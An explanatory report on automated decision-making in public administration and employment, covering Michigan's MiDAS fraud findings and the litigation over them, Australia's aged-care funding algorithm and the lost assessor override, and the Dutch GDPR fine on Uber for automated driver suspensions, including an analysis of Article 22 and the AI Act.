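Geskey testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to find fraud and had wanted fraud findings to be based on substantial evidence. The agency did not follow his advice. It is unclear whether he advised Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became director in April 2014, her predecessor, or both. Geskey and the manager who led the MiDAS project also looked into an allegation that the agency tended to treat all overpayments as fraud. They concluded that it did not, but the state's later review found thousands of cases in which it had.

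Moffett-Massey argued in her defence that nobody had automated such decisions before and that her staff had no reason to think it was forbidden. She said she switched off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015 because staff had told her there were too many of them. The following month a Labor Department official wrote to her that every fraud finding required a complete investigation and that an automated system could not make such a finding. She replied that the agency could find no such limit in the rules. Geskey, despite his earlier advice, later drafted a letter making the same argument. In November the department formally found that the agency had broken federal law.

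### Bauserman: suing the state

An earlier federal lawsuit ended in February 2017, when the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency signed an agreement that codified the changes it had made since August 2015. The agency announced the deal in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). People seeking damages from the state had to wait much longer.

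Grant Bauserman and other former recipients sued the agency in a state court in 2015. They argued that it had taken their property without due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing. The courts then spent seven years deciding whether such a case could go ahead. The state first argued that the claimants had missed a deadline. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court held that two of them had met it and a third had not, according to the Michigan Court of Appeals' *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*.

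The state then argued that Michigan law allowed no damages for this kind of violation. The Court of Appeals rejected that argument in December 2019, as did the Michigan Supreme Court in July 2022. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency*, the Supreme Court majority held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their constitutional rights, with two exceptions, one of which covers cases where state law already provides another remedy. Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reports that the vote was 4–3 and that the court had never ruled this way before.

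The state settled within months. The Center Square's *Michigan jobless agency to replace troubled computer system* puts the settlement at US$20 million, separate from the 2017 refunds.

### Cahoo: suing the officials and contractors

Cahoo and others sued 19 agency employees and three contractors (SAS, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions) in federal court in March 2017. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit let the due process claim proceed. The judges pointed out that "MiDAS did not create itself" and were not persuaded that using a computer made the case any different.

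In December 2020 the district court refused to let the claimants represent everyone affected, because the outcome would depend on whether each person had received the notices. That left a few individual claims. In 2021 the court dismissed the case against three more officials but ruled that the claims against Moffett-Massey, Geskey, FAST and CSG could go to trial. The two firms had argued that they caused no injury and that, as private companies, they could not be sued for violating constitutional rights. The court found enough evidence of causation to leave that question to a jury.

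The officials appealed again, and in June 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted them qualified immunity by two votes to one. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that earlier law had clearly established. The majority reasoned that the state had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of the four remaining claimants. The state had taken their money months or years later, after sending notices and offering appeals, and the majority found no precedent clearly establishing that this was unconstitutional. Batchelder argued that the harm occurred when MiDAS issued the fraud finding, because the agency imposed the debt then. In her view, only the questionnaire that came before the finding counted as protection.

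Her argument better fits how MiDAS worked, since the later appeals did little for people who never learned of the finding. The majority itself called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy" and thought it made no sense to let a program judge a person's intent. But the majority could hold the two officials responsible only for the wording of the forms, because neither side had linked the officials to the failures in delivering the letters.

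The case took so long partly because officials can appeal a denial of immunity before trial, and these officials did so twice. After the 2023 ruling, the claims against FAST and CSG were still pending in the district court.

### The replacement

The agency stopped the automatic fraud findings in 2015 but kept MiDAS for another 11 years. According to Bridge Michigan, Steve Gray, a claimants' advocate who had helped expose the false findings, became the agency's director in 2019 and inherited the software. During the pandemic the agency faced real fraud on a large scale. The Center Square puts the losses at US$8 billion to US$11 billion. Suspicion of fraud again delayed payments. Michigan Capitol Confidential, published by a think tank, the Mackinac Center, cites state auditors who found about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022. In nearly 80% of them, the agency had not made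 the related payments.

In November 2022 the agency chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for about US$78 million over ten years. Julia Dale, then the director, said the old closed system had left the agency largely dependent on its supplier for changes or its own data (WKAR, *UIA names Deloitte to replace current unemployment system*, 2022). The new system, MiUI, was due in 2025 but opened to employers in February 2026 and to claimants on 9 November 2026, after the agency shut down its online, telephone and office services for a week. Briscoe reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* (2026) that the state wants to automate routine steps so that staff have more time for complicated claims.

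It is too early to judge how accurately MiUI detects fraud. Deloitte also runs the separate system that decides who in Michigan qualifies for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. KFF Health News' *'I just wanted to give up'* (2026) found that this system had wrongly denied coverage to people with disabilities or given them more limited benefits. Deloitte said it had found no faults that routinely caused such denials. On MiUI, the agency's current director, Jason Palmer, said in CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* that people who could not file during the shutdown would face no penalty. He said they might still get a lateness notice, but his staff would deal with those cases.

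## Australia's aged-care tool: assessors who may not change the result

Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much the Australian government pays towards an older person's care at home. A trained assessor interviews the person first but has no legal power to change the algorithm's result, even when it is clinically inappropriate. On 26 October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had approved Robodebt's rules in 2017, found that the health department had administered this system unreasonably.

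The Support at Home programme funds services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening so that people can keep living in their own homes. According to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, more than 390,000 people had ongoing packages on 30 June 2026, and over 106,000 were waiting for the level of help already approved for them.

### From an interview to a funding class

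The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* (2025) divides the interview into 14 parts, including mobility, medicines, frailty, memory and thinking, behaviour, safety at home and the situation of any family carer. According to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*, the software scores the answers and applies rules to sort the person into one of eight funding classes. A second algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for a place.

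Such rules can go wrong even if every answer is correct. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the software awards up to 10 points each for difficulty with walking, memory and daily tasks, and that 10 to 14 points put a person in class 4 and 15 to 19 in class 5. A man with dementia who walks well scores 2, 8 and 4, a total of 14, which puts him in class 4. But he wanders out at night and gets lost. His good mobility lowers his score but increases the supervision he needs, because it allows him to wander. Whoever writes the rules could add a condition for this combination, but only if they thought of it beforehand. An assessor who has met him would see the problem at once.

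Annual funding ranges from A$10,731 in the lowest class to A$78,106 in the highest, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. A result one class too low or too high changes that funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

After the interview, an assessment delegate, who has the legal power to approve care, signs off the outcome. The delegate can't change the class or priority either, so on those two points the approval is a nominal review. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) notes that the professionals still help to prepare the support plan and approve certain services, within the limits the algorithm's result sets.

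The department insists that the system is not artificial intelligence. According to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*, it objected to a headline that used the term and pointed to the classification rules in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025. People did write those rules, so the system is a case of designed decision-making. But the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, eleven months after it took effect, so in practice a family could not work out why their mother was in class 3.

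### How assessors lost the override

Under official guidance from May 2025, assessors could accept or adjust the tool's result, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. By then the government had already decided to remove this power. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that officials told a Senate inquiry the decision dated from the months before the 2024–25 budget. At the same hearing, David Pocock, an independent senator, asked what assessors were for if they could not override the algorithm and it ignored their qualitative observations.

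The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing was still working out how to describe the change shortly before it took effect. Its *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom of information law, includes an email of 14 October 2025 in which officials circulated agreed "dot points on override". Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

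A few exceptions remain. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 7* (2026) gives instructions for overriding the result to move someone to restorative care, which helps people regain abilities, or to end-of-life care. These exceptions do not let an assessor move a person from class 3 to class 5.

In mid-2026 the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing added a way to correct answers after the interview. Its *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) lets a delegate return the questionnaire to the assessor for amendment. An expert quoted in The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* said the change created inefficiencies and avoided deeper questions about the tool.

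The new function helps when an assessor has recorded something wrongly, such as that a woman can shower alone when she can't. It doesn't help the man in the example, whose answers were all correct. It may also tempt a conscientious assessor who can't openly raise a client's class to record slightly worse mobility instead, much as Dutch clerks could influence a result by choosing how to enter a case. The file would then contain a false answer instead of an honest disagreement, and the department would have no sign that its rules had failed.

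The department has held assessors responsible for the outcomes. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department said the algorithm does not replace assessors' input, and that the independent MP Monique Ryan replied that it had "missed the point" by blaming them. A wrong class can come from an assessor's wrong answer or from a bad rule, and the assessor can be held responsible only for the answer. Yet the department was not checking assessors closely. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises the Guardian's coverage, says the Ombudsman found that the department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or verified that all assessors held the mandatory clinical qualifications. ANAO's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, a page by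 the national audit office, puts the value of those contracts at A$1.5 billion over five years.

### How often the results are wrong

Nobody has established how often the tool gives a wrong result. The Ombudsman did not test whether its results were clinically correct or count how many people received an incorrect one.

The way the tool was built gives some reason for concern. According to the article in the Hindustan Times, the best way to develop such a tool is to assess a large number of people, record what care they need, and then check whether the services they actually receive lead to good outcomes. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts used assessment answers to estimate how much support each person would need, and experts can disagree about that.

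The questionnaire also combines 11 separately validated tools, each with its own error rate. Suppose each gave the right reading 95% of the time and the errors were independent. The chance that all 11 were right for a given person would be

$$0.95^{11} \approx 0.57$$

This doesn't mean that 43% of people would be in the wrong class, because many small errors would not move anyone across a boundary and some would cancel out. Errors that all go in one direction would do more harm, and the same article warns that the algorithm may systematically give people less funding than experts would, particularly those with cognitive, safety or complex needs.

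Individual accounts are consistent with that warning but can't confirm it. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who has a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite considerable needs. The petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* describes a person with a brain tumour who was on level 3 of 4 under the previous programme. After a reassessment, the algorithm put them on level 3 of 8, which the petition calls "a fraction of the support". In *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (April 2026), MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, asked for an examination of the algorithm itself, not just the complaints. The Ombudsman's inquiry did not include the clinical test this would require.

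People can ask for a review of their result, and the outcomes of those reviews are the closest thing to public data on errors. The Aged Care Guide reported these figures in July 2026:

| Outcome of the review | Cases |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Total | 541 |

Reviewers decided 224 of these cases on their merits and changed 132 of them, or 59%, which shows that many of the complaints were justified. The error rate across all results is probably lower, because people ask for a review when they have reason to think their result is bad. But many people with a wrong result never ask. They often don't know how the scoring led to their class, and the process can be cumbersome and stressful.

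The 215 withdrawals make the figures even harder to interpret. Some of these people may have got a better result from a new assessment, while others may have given up or died. Only 24% of all 541 requests led to a changed decision.

The figures also don't separate decisions that changed because an assessor entered a wrong answer from those that changed because the rules produced a poor result from correct answers. Wrong answers would support the department's view that the problem lies with the input, while poor results from correct answers would support its critics. To settle the question, the department could take a random sample of completed assessments and ask clinicians to judge each person's needs without seeing the algorithm's result.

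### What the Ombudsman found

Iain Anderson, the Ombudsman, criticised how the department had designed, explained and supervised the system. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he found public information did not adequately explain how an assessor's inputs produce a result. Without more transparency, he wrote, the tool was a "technological black box".

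He also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on explaining and auditing automated decisions. The Commission had addressed both to the government as a whole, but the department could have published its own rules without waiting for a general law, and it eventually did so.

Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes Anderson's view that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent". He added that the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, and criticised it for making too little use of complaints to detect faults. This omission was serious because, without an override, complaints were one of the few ways the department could learn that a rule had failed.

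Other official bodies had raised similar concerns. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among the features of the programme that were "all too often accelerating decline". In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, two commissioners called human oversight, transparency and review essential for protecting older people.

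Anderson welcomed the information that the department released on 6 October but could not yet tell whether independent experts could use it to recalculate a person's result. To do so, an expert would apply the published rules to the answers from a real assessment and check whether they produced the class the person received. If they did not, either the published information would be incomplete or the software would not be following the rules.

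### How errors came to light in Arkansas

The second possibility has happened in the American state of Arkansas. Nurses there had used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received under Medicaid. From 2016 they filled in a questionnaire and an algorithm set the hours. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, and the nurse who assessed her could not change the figure.

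Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, sued the state. Colin Lecher's article *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018) describes two faults that emerged from the litigation. The supplier had installed a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes problems. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

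These were mistakes in applying the formula, whether or not the formula itself was fair, and it took a lawsuit to find them. In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the algorithm because the state had probably not given the public proper notice of the change. As with Robodebt, the challenge succeeded without a court having to decide how many individual results were wrong.

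### The government's case

Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, has argued that people remain central to the process. In an interview covered by HelloCare (2026), he said that a qualified assessor spends "many hours" gathering information. He says the automated step simply applies the Aged Care Rules, which must apply equally to everyone. The department says that funding is limited and that standardisation is a way to share it consistently and equitably.

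The rule against changing the result has some merit. Two people with the same needs should receive the same funding, whoever interviews them. Discretion can also be unfair, as it was when Dutch officials gave girls smaller student grants because girls could sew. An assessor who puts a client in a higher class doesn't meet the people who may have to wait longer as a result.

But consistency is of little use if the rule is wrong, since a formula that underrates dementia does so for everyone who has it. The department could also have kept the override and limited its misuse, for example by requiring written reasons and comparing how often assessors used it. It could then have used those records to find which rules failed most often. However, an override helps only if assessors can recognise a bad result, and that is difficult to test now that they have lost the power to change one.

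The argument that funds are limited is also open to dispute. Rebekha Sharkie, an MP for the small Centre Alliance party, told parliament that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. Citing the industry body Ageing Australia, she said providers could have supported 30,000 more people. Rae attributed the underspending to providers' lack of capacity. Either way, money went unspent while people waited, so a shortage of funds doesn't fully explain why the rules had to be so strict that year.

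Finally, the department argued that it had tested the tool in 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and had revised the classification algorithm using what it learned from over 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to the Aged Care Guide, it emerged at Senate estimates hearings, where senators question officials, that the department had never trialled the algorithm before the rollout. Rintoul reports in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* that officials also acknowledged that nobody had been consulted on the final version.

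The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A trial of the questions can show that assessors understand them and answer them in similar ways, but not that the rules turn those answers into the right class. If assessors could still adjust results in May 2025, as that month's guidance said, the earlier assessments did not test a system in which they can't.

### Proposed changes

Anderson made ten recommendations. The main one is to change the law so that assessment delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department only "noted" it and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases, which the government had announced on 16 October and expects to begin in January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer to the department any result they consider wrong, and the department can review it in exceptional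 circumstances.

Anderson doubted that this would be enough. The procedure leaves the decision with officials who have not met the person. If the department interprets "exceptional" strictly, the procedure will also exclude the ordinary case in which someone is placed one class too low and loses several thousand dollars a year.

The government has also commissioned an independent review of the classification and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027. The review could supply the missing clinical evidence if the reviewers compare the algorithm's results with independent judgements of need.

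A private member's bill from the opposition's aged-care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, would restore the override by letting assessors vary a result that their clinical judgement indicates is inaccurate, HelloCare (2026) reports. It would also require notices to explain how the tool was used, and give people assessed since November 2025 the right to seek a reassessment. The Senate has passed the bill but the House of Representatives has not, and the petition quoted above accuses the government of blocking it there.

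In November 2026 the Senate committee examining Support at Home published an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention during assessment. Its chair, the Greens senator Penny Allman-Payne, said the system was systematically rationing care. Labor's senators declined to comment on the recommendations until the final report. The committee has extended its inquiry to November 2027. Unless the government acts sooner or the House passes Ruston's bill, assessors could spend a second full year without the power to correct a result.

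## Uber's automated suspensions and Europe's rule against purely automated decisions

Since 2018, EU law has restricted both companies and public agencies in using software to make decisions about people without human involvement. On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking this rule. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software had locked drivers out of the app they needed for work before anyone looked at their cases. Uber has appealed.

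### What the regulator found

Uber's software monitored drivers' behaviour and passenger ratings, and suspended accounts it flagged for possible fraud. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Sterling, 2026) gives two grounds for suspicion: taking an unnecessary detour to inflate the fare, and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings could also lead to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case.

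Both grounds for suspicion depend on what the driver intended, and trip data are only indirect evidence of that. A driver may leave the shortest route because a road is closed, or cancel a trip because the passenger is threatening. An employee could learn the reason by asking the driver. Software that only compares the route with a map would flag honest and dishonest detours alike.

The authority also found that Uber had not adequately told drivers that software was making these decisions. The authority has not published how many drivers were affected or how much of the fine relates to each breach, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

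The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) caps such fines at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's turnover in 2025 was about €44.5 billion, so the maximum was roughly €1.78 billion. The fine was 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. Sterling ranks it as the second-largest GDPR fine so far, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

The case began when 171 French drivers went to a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which complained on their behalf to the French regulator. The regulator passed the case to its Dutch counterpart because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. Sources disagree on when the complaint was made. The Swiss association PersonalData.IO, on the drivers' side, dates it to 2019 in its press release *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026). The French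 regulator says 2020, and A&L Goodbody's *290m fine imposed on Uber by Dutch data protection watchdog* gives June 2020 for the first complaint and September 2021 for a second. The same drivers' complaints had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, over information owed to drivers, and €290 million in 2024, over transfers of their data to the United States.

### Uber's reply

Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate the suspended accounts without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent deactivations, which contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings. The evidence on this point is not public, and the appeal may settle the dispute.

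Uber called the fine disproportionate, saying that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. It told Just Auto, a trade publication, that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that the company now offers human reviews, robust safeguards and a chance to appeal. The authority agrees that the practices have stopped.

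Uber's argument is relevant because the GDPR requires regulators to consider how many people a breach affected. Divided among 126 people, the fine would come to about €6.5 million each, which does sound disproportionate, but the 126 are only those who lost their accounts for one reason in one year. The figure excludes everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud or temporarily for low ratings. Without those numbers, nobody outside the case can judge Uber's argument. Even during a brief suspension, a driver loses every fare.

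The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a computer should not make decisions with major consequences on its own. Daring Fireball's *Dutch Regulator Fines Uber $1 Billion Suspending Dishonest Drivers* (2026), a post on a technology blog, raises another objection, that managers set the policies and devices merely measured compliance. It compares Verdier's statement to a description of HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The objection is fair as a point about responsibility, because people at Uber chose to make a flag trigger a suspension. But it doesn't answer the legal complaint that nobody checked whether the policy had been applied correctly to a particular driver.

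### Article 22, clause by clause

Uber broke Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such processing includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability. Article 22 is worded as a right, but Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, explains that it works as a prohibition, so it protects drivers even if they don't object.

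Europe's rule applies to decisions that are "solely" automated. European regulators have rejected a literal reading of that word, which would exempt any company that had an employee click "approve". Under their guidelines, as summarised in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on Dutch case law, the human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

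The rule covers decisions that have legal effects, such as ending a contract or refusing a statutory benefit, and decisions with "similarly significant" effects, meaning those that affect someone about as seriously. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Losing access to paid work easily qualifies, but the choice of which advertisement someone sees generally does not.

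**The exceptions.** The second paragraph allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation.
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

Regulators interpret "necessary" strictly, so a company can't justify automation just because it is cheaper if a less intrusive method would work. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful when a driver who refuses it can't work.

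When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the rule's third paragraph gives the person at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their side and to contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards. Under the fourth paragraph, an organisation may base an automated decision on sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. It needs safeguards in either case.

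Under the European guidelines, the funding decisions made with Australia's aged-care tool would probably count as solely automated, because the delegate who signs them has no authority to change the class. But Article 22 has an exception for decisions authorised by law, so a European parliament could still allow the same arrangement if it added suitable safeguards. Article 22 would therefore not necessarily restore assessors' power to override the tool.

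### The Amsterdam rulings

Before the regulator acted, some drivers had gone to court over whether Uber's decisions were based "solely" on automated processing. Uber had told four of them by message that it had permanently deactivated their accounts for fraud, and only one message gave any details. The company argued that people had made these decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software called ERAF looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts besides the software's output.

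In March 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as human intervention, according to WageIndicator's *UBER BV / Uber drivers (deactivation of drivers' accounts)*. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the outcome, and the judges saw no evidence that it had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The judges found the reviews little more than "a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the barristers' chambers Fountain Court. The fourth driver lost because Uber had held a personal interview before deactivating the account.

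The court ruled against Uber because the company could not show that its employees had done more than approve the software's results automatically. The court did not establish that this was all they had done. Putting the burden of proof on the company helps drivers, who cannot see what happens inside a risk team. It also lets a company improve its legal position by keeping better records, even if its reviewers become no more willing to disagree with the software.

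The ruling also weakens part of Uber's defence against the fine. The company says it did not permanently deactivate suspected fraudsters without human review, but the court found that the review in these three cases was not enough.

### What explanation a person is owed

The appeal court issued two other rulings the same day, in cases that London drivers had brought against Uber and its competitor Ola with the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union. The drivers wanted to know how algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated the probability that they were committing fraud. The court granted most of their requests. According to Metikoš, it required the companies to disclose which factors they had considered and how much weight each carried at an aggregated level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision.

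Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets and, in Uber's case, help people to evade its fraud checks. Evasion is a real risk, since a driver who knows that the software flags detours of more than two kilometres can keep each detour just under that length. But the judges held that the risk could not justify withholding everything. Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

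Two years later the EU's Court of Justice dealt with the same question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that she might not pay. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not understand it. Telling her how far different data would have changed the outcome might be a suitable way to explain it.

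For an Uber driver, such an explanation might say, to use invented numbers, that the software flagged 14 of 60 trips for detours and would have left the account open if it had flagged fewer than eight. The driver could then look up the 14 trips and find that roadworks explained nine of them. A driver told only of "fraudulent activity" has nothing to check. The Court said that if a company claims an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

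Metikoš criticises the Dutch rulings for granting this right only where a decision is solely automated. If an employee really makes the final decision, the person affected may get no explanation of the algorithm, however much it contributed. The Austrian data protection authority took a broader view in 2020 and granted a request about a partly automated decision. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* did not resolve the disagreement, because it concerned a decision within Article 22.

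### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

A company might also try to avoid Article 22 by dividing the work, so that one firm calculates a score and another formally decides. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA estimated how likely a person was to repay, and lenders used the estimate to approve or refuse loans. After a bank refused one applicant, SCHUFA disclosed the score and the general method but not the weight it gave each factor. It argued that it had decided nothing, since any harm came from the bank's independent decision.

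The Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the firm that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

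The Court did not say how strong the influence has to be. A bank that turns down nearly everyone below a certain score clearly draws strongly on it, while one that also examines income, debts and an applicant's explanation may not. It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies within a single company. If Uber's risk team approved almost every flag from ERAF, drivers could argue by analogy that the flag was the decision. But the Court was concerned with a gap between two organisations, and Uber controls both the software and the final decision.

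Regulators and courts have since applied Article 22 to other scores. PPC Land reports that the Austrian authority ruled automated credit scoring indicators unlawful in September 2025, and that two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores.

### Britain's more permissive rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which allow solely automated decisions more widely. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's comparison of the two regimes, *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the main difference is that a British company may rely on its "legitimate interests". This general ground for using personal data applies unless the person's own interests outweigh the company's. Preventing fraud is a likely example. Decisions based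 on sensitive data remain more tightly restricted.

In return, the company must tell people about automated decisions and let them make their case, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Mills & Reeve warn that Uber's old procedure might not have been legal in Britain either, and that giving drivers poor information would be a problem there too. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, so British companies, like Dutch ones, can't avoid these duties by adding a nominal review.

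The EU's general rule requires meaningful human involvement before a decision takes effect, while in Britain a company can often suspend someone first and review the case if they complain. Later review may be adequate for a delivery worker who gets an answer within an hour, but it protects only people who know they can ask for it. Michigan also offered appeals, and most of the people MiDAS accused of fraud never used them. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority found in a 2026 survey that nearly two in five residents did not know they had a right to human intervention.

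EU law may move in the same direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the new text, an organisation could decide by automated means alone even if a human could have made the decision. This would make it easier to argue that automation is "necessary" for a contract, and Uber's case might have ended differently under this rule.

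### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act addresses the problem through system design. It classes some AI systems as high-risk, including those that decide on hiring or dismissal, evaluate workers' performance, assess eligibility for essential public benefits or score creditworthiness. Suppliers must build these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

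When a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that seriously affects someone, the Act also gives that person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The Commission's proposal contained no such right when Metikoš wrote in 2023. The final version covers decisions made "on the basis of" a system's output, even if they are not solely automated, so it partly meets his objection to the Amsterdam rulings.

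Workers won't get these protections until 2 December 2027, because the EU has postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems. The Commission also interprets the Act as excluding software that only applies rules written by people, which Article 22 does cover. ERAF may be software of this kind.

The EU's 2024 directive on platform work protects drivers more directly. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

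### What Article 22 catches

The rulings show fairly precisely which procedures Article 22 covers. The last row is an inference from the guidelines, since none of these cases decided the point.

| Procedure | Covered by Article 22? |
|---|---|
| Software suspends a driver and nobody looks at the case | Yes |
| Two employees confirm a fraud flag, but the company can't show what they contributed | Yes, according to the Amsterdam appeal court |
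| An employee interviews the driver before deactivating the account | No, according to the same court |
| A credit agency issues a score, and the bank refuses almost everyone who scores badly | Yes, and the score itself is the decision |
| A reviewer has the time, information and authority to disagree, but rarely does | Probably not |

The last arrangement is the hardest to judge from outside. Suppose reviewers confirm 98 of every 100 fraud flags. If 98 of the flags are correct, the reviewers may be doing their job well. If only 25 are correct, as in the earlier example of a fraud model, at least 73 honest people lose their accounts despite the review. The confirmation rate is the same in both cases, so a regulator would have to re-examine a random sample of flagged drivers to find out which case it was looking at. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance of March 2025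 says that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when warranted. That is the right standard, but the wording of a law can't guarantee that reviewers will meet it.

Article 22 also does little to ensure that a decision is correct. Uber could have paid someone to study every low-rated driver's file and still deactivated the same drivers, even if passengers' ratings reflected prejudice. In the 2015 version of Robodebt, staff handled the cases but applied the same unlawful averaging. Other laws, including those on discrimination and the accuracy of personal data, have to address bad decision rules.

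### How long enforcement took

According to A&L Goodbody's dates, the Dutch authority opened its investigation in April 2021, ten months after the first complaint, and imposed the fine more than five years later. Uber had ended the practices about four years before it was fined. The fine may deter other companies, but it came too late to restore any driver's access to work.

The fine may also be reduced. Uber is still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024, and PPC Land cites an analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under legal challenge. The drivers who went to court themselves won a ruling more than three years before the regulator's decision, but only after losing at first instance, and they then had to pursue Uber for penalties.

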